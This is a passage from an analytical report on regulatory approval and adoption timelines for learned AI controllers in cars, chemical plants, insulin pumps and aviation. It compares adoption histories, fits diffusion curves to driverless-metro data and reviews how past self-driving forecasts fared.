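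China is moving from local permission towards requiring national approval in advance. Cities licensed the first robotaxis, and in August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing allowed the technology company Baidu to charge for driverless rides in parts of both cities. For cars that people buy, the industry ministry approves individual models. It approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, limiting both to certain roads and low or moderate speeds. It had already restricted testing unfinished driving software on customers after a car using a driver-assistance system crashed in March 2025, killing three students.

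China's next step is a mandatory national standard that will add detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 to the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the standard's text was finished and going through approval by June. Supervised systems are already common, since more than 60% of new Chinese cars have advanced driver assistance. Tesla's system is available only on a limited basis (EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December*, 2026).

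### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them, and its operators must balance heat, flow and liquid level to meet the product's specification. At a JSR chemical plant, the usual automatic controls could not handle one such column, so staff adjusted its valves by hand. In early 2022, a trained model controlled those valves for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the model, called this a world first.

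The controller uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, rather than a neural network. "Kernel" means that the program estimates how good an action is by comparing the plant's present state with states from its training. "Factorial" means that it handles the valves separately where it can. Four valves with five possible adjustments each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, but only 20 options need scoring if each valve is treated separately. The algorithm also limits how far each round of training can change the controller's behaviour, which makes learning steadier. Engineers trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator before connecting it to the plant.

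After the first test the controller ran for almost a year. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently, according to Yokogawa (2023). The project had started in 2020 with a government subsidy for industrial safety technology (Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*), so the controller took about three years to go from proposal to regular use.

Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, a reprint of the companies' announcement, reports that the controller cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual operation. The plant was using manual operation because nothing else had worked. A column that conventional controls already run well would probably save much less.

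ENEOS Materials could decide for itself whether to use the controller, because chemical safety law generally makes the operating company responsible for the whole plant and does not require type approval for a control algorithm. Its staff could return to manual control, which they had used for years, and chemical plants have separate shutdown systems and relief valves that work whatever the controller does. A column also changes over minutes or hours, so staff have time to notice a problem. A poor command would most likely produce a batch that can't be sold. A year without a failure would only support a claim that the controller fails less than once in about 2,900 hours, which would be useless for an aircraft but may be good enough for a chemical plant.

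### Insulin doses from a neural network

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. Many now wear a glucose sensor and a pump, linked by a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. One kind of program, called model predictive control, simulates the patient's glucose over the next few hours and searches for the doses that will keep it closest to the target. The search takes a lot of computing for a small wearable device.

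Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to give the same doses as the original program without the search, which took a sixth of the computing. In a trial published in 2024, 15 adults spent 20 hours on each system, in random order. Their glucose was in the recommended range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and too low 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. Given identical inputs, the two differed on average by 0.031 units of insulin an hour, or about three quarters of a unit a day, compared with the roughly 40 units a day that many adults use.

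A later pilot put a much smaller network into everyday use, taking up 11 kilobytes compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports that six adults used their usual system for one week and the new system, AIDANET, for another. When researchers compared the network's commands with those of the original algorithm, 99% differed by less than 0.032 units, and none differed when glucose was already too low. If a pump gives a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day.

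The participants' average glucose fell from 168 to 161 milligrams per decilitre in the week with AIDANET. This doesn't show that a neural network doses better, because the difference is small compared with the variation among six people, and AIDANET also differed from their usual systems in working without users entering their meals. The trials were also too short to measure rare harm. Forty-two patient-days without a serious event would show only that such events happen less than once every 14 patient-days.

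These trials needed only permission to experiment. In the United States, such a trial needs an ethics board's consent and, if the device poses a significant risk, that of the Food and Drug Administration. The agency has cleared conventional dosing programs for sale since the late 2010s, so a company that wanted to sell a learned one would have an established route to follow. If the automatic program stops, the pump can return to a preset rate, and patients can go back to dosing themselves. The original algorithm defines what the network must do, as the collision avoidance table did for the network that researchers compressed it into for aircraft, so testers can compare the network with the algorithm on millions of simulated cases. That makes approval easier, but a network that must match the original can improve on it only by being smaller and using less power.

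### Light approval or limited harm

| Case | Time from first test to regular use | Approval needed beforehand | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in Phoenix | 11 years | Very little | Automatic checks, then stopping |
| Tesla in the Netherlands | About 18 months of official testing | National type approval | The driver |
| Distillation column | About 1 year | The plant owner's decision | Operators and shutdown systems |
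| Insulin network | Not yet in regular use | Permission for trials | Preset dose and the patient |

These cases show that learned controllers can enter service within a decade of their first serious tests, but not that a regulator will quickly approve one whose failure would kill people before anyone could step in. Waymo comes closest to that situation, but it started in a state with few requirements and built most of its safety record after entering service, which an airliner manufacturer could not do.

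The Dutch decision is the best evidence that learned control can succeed even where the law is strict. RDW took less than two years to examine an end-to-end network before any customer could use it. But RDW could rely on the driver in its safety argument, and it did not have to decide how often the network would crash without supervision. EASA makes a similar distinction by offering guidance for AI that assists pilots years before guidance for AI that replaces them.

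How quickly an industry can learn from experience may matter as much as the law. A taxi fleet can collect hundreds of millions of miles in a few years, and most of its mistakes are dents or minor injuries that engineers can study. Operators of a distillation column have time to correct it. If this explanation is right, aviation would adopt learned controllers slowly even if manufacturers could certify their own aircraft, because its worst failures are too rare to learn from. The American record cannot separate the two explanations, since Waymo had both light regulation and plentiful data. The new UN rules should provide a better test, because a driverless car approved under them in Europe would have a fleet's worth of data but no human supervisor, and its manufacturer could not certify it.

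## Forecasting approval from past adoption, and how earlier forecasts fared

A simple way to forecast when regulators will approve learned controllers is to average the time earlier technologies took from first test to first service. Fly-by-wire took 16 years, digital engine control eight or nine, and Waymo's driverless taxis 11, for an average of about 12. A neural network helped control the X-36 in December 1998, so by this method airliners should have had one by the end of 2010. If the count starts with the X-62A in December 2022 instead, the forecast becomes the end of 2034.

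The 2010 date passed without an approval. Fitting curves and asking experts are more careful methods, but their record on driverless trains and cars is also poor.

### The histories compared

| Technology | First test to first service | First service to half of new products | First service to half of all in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-wire on airliners | 16 years | 15 years | 27–30 years (estimate) |
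| Digital engine control | 8–9 years | 9 years or less (new designs) | Unknown |
| Driverless metros | Unknown | More than 42 years | More than 42 years |
| Stability control in cars | Unknown | 9–16 years | 20 years |
| Automatic emergency braking | Unknown | 13–14 years | 22 years (forecast) |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | 11 years | Not yet | Not yet |
| Neural networks in flight controls | 28 years so far | – | – |

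Driverless metros have spread the most slowly of the technologies in the table, even though they carried passengers seven years before the first fly-by-wire airliner. The lag from first test to first service is known for only three of the technologies, partly because carmakers rarely announce when they first tested a feature.

### Fitting a curve to driverless metros

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as potential buyers run out, according to VoxEU's *Technology diffusion trajectories*, which adds that some technologies follow other paths. Kar, Bonnefoy and Hansman, in *Dynamics of Implementation of Mitigating Measures to Reduce CO2 Emissions*, found that past changes in aviation generally followed such S-shaped curves, and slowly. The usual formula for one is the logistic curve,

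share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the year in which the share reaches half and *k* sets the speed. On this curve, the ratio of products with the technology to products without it grows by the same percentage every year. Its logarithm therefore rises in a straight line, and two dates are enough to fit it.

UITP counted 662 km of driverless metro out of 10,922 km at the end of 2013, and 2,279 km out of 20,453 km at the end of 2023. The ratio of driverless to other metro was therefore 662 / 10,260 = 0.0645 in 2013 and 2,279 / 18,174 = 0.1254 in 2023. The natural logarithms are −2.741 and −2.076, a rise of 0.0665 a year. When half of all metro is driverless, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the curve gets there after another

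2.076 / 0.0665 ≈ 31 years

or in about 2054. Other pairs of years from the same data give very different answers.

| Years used | Yearly rise in the logarithm | Year when half of metro is driverless |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2018 | 0.0155 | 2190 |
| 2013 and 2023 | 0.0665 | 2054 |
| 2020 and 2023 | 0.1509 | 2037 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 0.0865 | 2047 |

Extrapolating from the previous five years at the end of 2018 would have put the halfway point more than a century later than the same calculation in 2023. Much of the difference comes from 2021, when driverless length rose from 1,277 to 1,720 km.

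The 2037 forecast also fails a check against the rate of construction. Cities have been opening about 1,050 km of metro a year, which would bring the world total to about 34,900 km by late 2037. For half of that, 17,450 km, to be driverless, driverless metro would have to grow by about 15,200 km while only 14,400 km of new line opened. Even if every new line were driverless, operators would still have to convert more than 700 km of existing line.

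Early data are also a poor guide to where a curve will level off. The formula assumes that driverless trains will eventually run on every line. Suppose instead that their share can never pass 50% because the old lines are too hard to convert. A curve with that ceiling fits the 2013 and 2023 figures just as well. It predicts a share of 18.7% in 2033, while the curve without a ceiling predicts 19.6%. UITP's counts are not precise enough to tell the two apart, even though only the curve without a ceiling ever reaches 50%, which it does in 2054.

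### The Bass model and published adoption lags

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model that explains the S-shape by how buyers behave. Liu, in *Clean Sky*, cites it in work on how new aircraft technology spreads. If a fraction *F* of all potential buyers already has the product, the fraction of the others who buy it this year is

*p* + *qF*

The number *p* measures how willing people are to buy something that nobody else has, and *q* measures how strongly they copy earlier buyers. Starting from zero, the share reaches half after

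ln(2 + *q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

years. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 30%, that takes 11 years. If *p* is only 0.1%, because buyers are wary of going first, it takes 19.

Wary first buyers are common in safety-critical industries, so the model plausibly explains slow starts there. But Bass designed it for consumer durables, which many people buy independently. Two companies decide whether large airliners have fly-by-wire, and each decides only when it launches a new design. The model also covers only the period after buyers can first get a product, so it cannot predict how long a regulator will take to approve the product.

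*It takes long from invention to commercialization*, on themindworks.me, summarises a 2015 UK Energy Research Centre review of 14 innovations, which took an average of 39 years to get from invention to widespread use. Those that replaced an existing product averaged 29 years, and those that created a new market averaged 42. A learned controller usually replaces an existing controller, so 29 years seems the better guide. It is a rough one, though, because the averages imply that only about three of the 14 innovations were replacements.

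How soon a product reaches the market also depends on why it was developed. In *Successful innovation*, published by the Finnish research centre VTT, Palmberg found that innovations reached the market sooner when they answered customer demand or filled a niche, and later when they came from scientific research. Learned flight controls came mainly from research, while the controller for the Japanese distillation column solved a problem that the plant already had. Airliners are an especially difficult market for radical ideas. In *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, Spinardi and Slayton (2015) write that the basic design of long-range airliners had changed only incrementally in fifty years, and examine how the risks of departing from it held back three alternatives that were more efficient.

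### Testing what predicts quick adoption

If a few features explained why some technologies spread sooner than others, forecasters could check whether learned controllers have them. The table shows how well each of ten candidate features fits the adoption histories.

| Possible predictor | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe failures | Engine control came sooner than fly-by-wire | PilotEye only warns the pilot, but still has no approval |
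| Independent fallback | Plant operators could take over the distillation column | PilotEye's pilot can still look out of the window |
| Closed environment | Metros ran without staff in 1981 | Waymo started on open streets |
| Authority increased in steps | Waymo gradually gave trained models more work | The Britannia's engine control had full authority in 1957 |
| Immediate savings | The distillation column used 40% less steam | Boeing knew how much weight fly-by-wire could save long before it used it |
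| Prior military use | Fighters had fly-by-wire before airliners | The Air Force paid for the X-36 neural network flights in 1998 |
| Agreed standard | Mercedes won Level 3 approval 18 months after the UN rule | The FAA approved the PW2037 almost ten years before its rule |
| Mandate | Stability control reached every new car | Emergency braking reached 78% of models with no mandate in force |
| No serious accidents | Cruise closed after its San Francisco crash | Fly-by-wire spread despite four A320 crashes |
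| Short product life | Metro tunnels last longest and driverless metros spread slowest | Cars and airliners both last about 25 years, but car features spread faster |

Every candidate predictor has a counterexample, so none is reliable by itself. An independent fallback is the closest thing to a requirement for learned controllers. All those now in regular use have one, whether it is a driver, a plant's operators or software that checks a car's path. PilotEye shows that a fallback doesn't guarantee quick approval.

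Some factors affect only part of the adoption process. Closing off the track helped safety authorities accept driverless trains but did not persuade most cities to buy them. Governments usually mandate car features that are already on sale, so a mandate does little to bring forward the first sale. Product life limits how fast a fleet can change, but comparing cars with airliners suggests that the time between new designs also matters. Carmakers redesign their models every few years, while Boeing launched the 777 more than a decade after the 767.

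With so few histories, a predictor can easily fit by luck. Suppose a researcher classes five technologies as quick or slow and then decides by coin toss whether each one has a certain feature. The chance that the feature separates the quick from the slow perfectly, in one direction or the other, is 2 in 32. If the researcher tries ten such features, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

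The histories also leave out most failures. Engineers can calculate a lag for fly-by-wire because airlines adopted it. The F-8's method of comparing different kinds of sensor also worked in flight, but operational aircraft made little use of it, so it has no adoption lag to include in an average. Leaving out such cases makes adoption look faster than it is. The comparison should also include neural networks, which after 28 years are still not used in airliners' flight controls, even though their final lag is unknown.

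### What companies predicted for self-driving cars

Around 2017, executives at carmakers and technology companies made confident predictions about self-driving cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked 20 of them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he found that 18 were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true.

Consultants and analysts were often just as optimistic. In 2017, the think tank RethinkX forecast that shared self-driving electric cars would make up 60% of American vehicles by 2030, while the total number of cars fell to 44 million (Electric Cars Report, 2017). That would mean about 26 million shared self-driving cars, or 6,600 times Waymo's present fleet. The same year, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected such cars to cover about a quarter of all American miles by 2030 (METRO Magazine). By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles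 in total without a human driver, less than 0.01% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

Tesla's forecasts have a longer record of delay. Since 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised buyers a car that drives itself unsupervised. *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026) reports that he also said half of the American population might be able to use the company's robotaxis by the end of 2025. In October 2026 the service covered parts of six metropolitan areas. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla then gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. At first, owners will have to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet, so the cars will drive themselves only where that service runs.

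On 3 December, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised self-driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, points out that this was a personal forecast, separate from company guidance and from any regulator's approval. Even if the software works everywhere in 2027, using it without supervision could still be illegal in most places.

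Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo was offering something that looked like one in San Francisco in 2024. He does not count this as a full miss, because remote staff help the cars. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for confirmation than the staff could answer promptly, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The reliance on remote staff is a fair objection to calling the service fully driverless, but passengers were already riding with nobody at the wheel.

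Brooks also noted in January 2026 that Waymo operated in five American cities and had promised five more that year. By late 2026 it was in 15 metropolitan areas. His forecast that such services will not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 now looks less secure, though Waymo would still have to grow very quickly to disprove it.

Litman (2026) observes in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* that most optimistic predictions about self-driving cars come from people with a financial interest in the industry, who compare the cars with digital cameras and smartphones. Cars last longer, cost more and face stricter regulation than either. The forecasters also tended to assume that most of the difficult work was finished once a prototype worked, when developers still had to handle rare situations and collect evidence of safety.

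### What forecasters expect now

The consultancy McKinsey surveys industry experts about every two years. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that the experts' expected dates for self-driving cars moved back by two to three years between 2021 and 2023, so the expected wait was at least as long in 2023 as in 2021. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports a smaller delay of one to two years in the following survey. The experts now expect large-scale global use of robotaxis in 2030 and viable driverless trucks in 2032. If the robotaxi date keeps slipping by one year every two years, robotaxis will reach that scale in 2035.

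The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) predicts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035. It, too, considers earlier forecasts overly optimistic. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* ruled out widespread autonomous driving for the next decade.

Forecasts for robotaxis look sounder than those for self-driving private cars. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous Vehicle Market Forecast to Grow Ridesharing Presence* projects that the United States will have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030 and that they will account for 8% of the market for app-booked rides. Waymo would have to expand its fleet of 4,000 cars by about 72% a year to reach that number by the end of 2030, and it plans to grow much faster than that in 2027.

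Waymo's plan to add 16,000 cars by the end of 2027 would also break an earlier pattern. BCG's *Here at Last* found that an operator typically adds only 250 to 300 cars a year in a city and needs six to ten years to cover 80% of its target area. Waymo's plan works out to more than 1,000 cars for each area it now serves.

For private cars, Goldman Sachs' *Partially Autonomous Cars Forecast to Comprise 10 Percent of New Vehicle Sales* lowered its 2030 forecast for Level 3 from about 12% of global sales to at most 10%. Even 10% looks high now that BMW and Mercedes have dropped their Level 3 systems from new models. In McKinsey's 2023 survey, 52% of experts expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher. In its latest survey, 39% expect this, while 49% expect the mass market to centre on advanced Level 2 systems in 2035.

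Based on the history of earlier vehicle technologies, Litman expects self-driving cars to make up half of new vehicles in 2045 at the earliest and half of the fleet in 2060. That 15-year gap is rather long compared with automatic emergency braking, which should need only eight or nine years to get from half of new models to half of registered vehicles. At that pace, self-driving cars would reach half of the fleet in about 2054. However, features spread quickly late in their adoption when they are mandatory or cheap, and self-driving systems may be neither.

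General surveys about AI are of little use for forecasting safety approvals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. An office worker can start using a language model the day it comes out, without waiting for a regulator, so this forecast is little guide to how long approval takes.

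Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also work badly for distant dates. Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if a regulator has approved a learned controller for an airliner, and a trader thinks there is an even chance. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only

$0.50 / 1.04⁹ ≈ $0.35

so the price understates the probability unless the market pays interest. Markets are more useful for events a few months away, such as the European vote on Tesla's system.

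### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

EASA surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. The survey closed in January 2024 and received 231 valid responses (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7, and an acceptance score of 1 to 3 counted as a rejection. 171 respondents (74%) rejected at least one use, although the survey's summary gives two-thirds, a figure repeated in Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

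The finding that 74% of people rejected at least one use makes the answers sound more hostile than they were, because each person had eight chances to reject something. If the rejections were independent, a rejection rate of only about 16% for each use would produce that figure. Sceptical people probably rejected several uses, so the true rate for each was higher, but the average score across all the questions was 4.4, slightly on the positive side of the midpoint.

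In one case that comes close to a learned controller, an AI system automatically takes over during a difficult landing and makes the aircraft climb away. Respondents were close to neutral about it, with an average acceptance of 4.27. They were least comfortable (3.62) with AI taking over the work of air traffic controllers, who might then lose the skill to step in when it failed. They were most comfortable (5.17) with AI assigning airlines to airport terminals, which does not directly affect safety.

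The respondents agreed more clearly on the need for regulation than on whether they wanted AI. For each use where EASA asked about regulation, at least 80% said it was necessary. But the survey is a weak guide to the views of aviation professionals in general. EASA sent it to its own AI community and advertised it online for three weeks, and three quarters of respondents worked directly with AI. Only 17% worked for national authorities, whose staff would help decide on approval.

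### Whether faster AI progress will shorten approval

People did almost all the engineering in the histories above. AI systems can now do a growing share of it, from test plans to proofs, which is the best reason to think that past lags will be a poor guide to future ones. BCG expects advanced AI to eventually take over some of the work of launching robotaxis in a city. About two thirds of McKinsey's experts think that end-to-end learning will cut development costs by at least 10%.

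The Bell 525 suggests that a lot of time could be saved. Four aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year could have completed its 3,000 test hours in nine months instead of 11 years. Bell spent most of the other ten years on other work, including an accident investigation, design changes, software and laboratory work. AI could speed up some of this, but engineers also have to pause flights while they fix the problems that testing reveals.

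How much time AI saves overall depends on the work that it can't speed up. If a fraction *f* of the process becomes *s* times as fast, the new duration is

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

of the old one. Suppose an approval takes ten years, six of them spent on design, analysis and documents. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the approval takes 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years. If only four of the ten years are work of this kind, it still takes 6.4. Nobody has published a breakdown of a real approval that would settle which example is closer.

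Field evidence is the hardest part to speed up, because the rule of three requires the same number of failure-free hours however sophisticated the controller is. AI may build better simulators, but engineers still need real flights to check them. Proofs help only with dangers that someone can state precisely.

Rapid progress can make approval harder. If better networks appear every few months, a frozen network that spends five years in approval will be badly out of date when it enters service, but a developer who replaces it with a newer one has to repeat some of the approval work. This matters less for cars sold in the United States, where their software needs no advance approval.

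Regulators and committees also need time to agree. An AI system could draft answers to the 1,800 comments on ED-324 in a day, but committee members would still have to accept them, and the public needs time to respond to a proposed rule. ED-324 and PilotEye both missed their dates while AI improved enormously. That is only weak evidence against faster approval, because the most capable tools arrived near the end of the period and cautious organisations were slow to use them. But McKinsey's experts also raised their estimates of what advanced autonomous driving will cost to develop, despite the progress in AI, and McKinsey suggests that one reason is the high cost of validation.

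AI would have less effect on how fast a technology spreads after approval. Fly-by-wire took 16 years to go from first test to first service. If AI had cut that to four years, the technology would still have taken 31 to 34 years to reach half of the Airbus and Boeing fleet. Airlines could replace their aircraft sooner if AI also made new designs much cheaper or much better, but factories would still have to build the new aircraft.

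AI progress might also reduce the demand for learned controllers. Garmin's Autoland shows how much a hand-written program can do when engineers can state every rule. If AI systems become good at writing such programs, with requirements and tests that a reviewer can trace line by line, a manufacturer could get much of the benefit of machine learning through the existing approval process. Aircraft would then become more automated without neural networks controlling them. Tasks such as recognising an obstacle in a camera image would still need a trained model.
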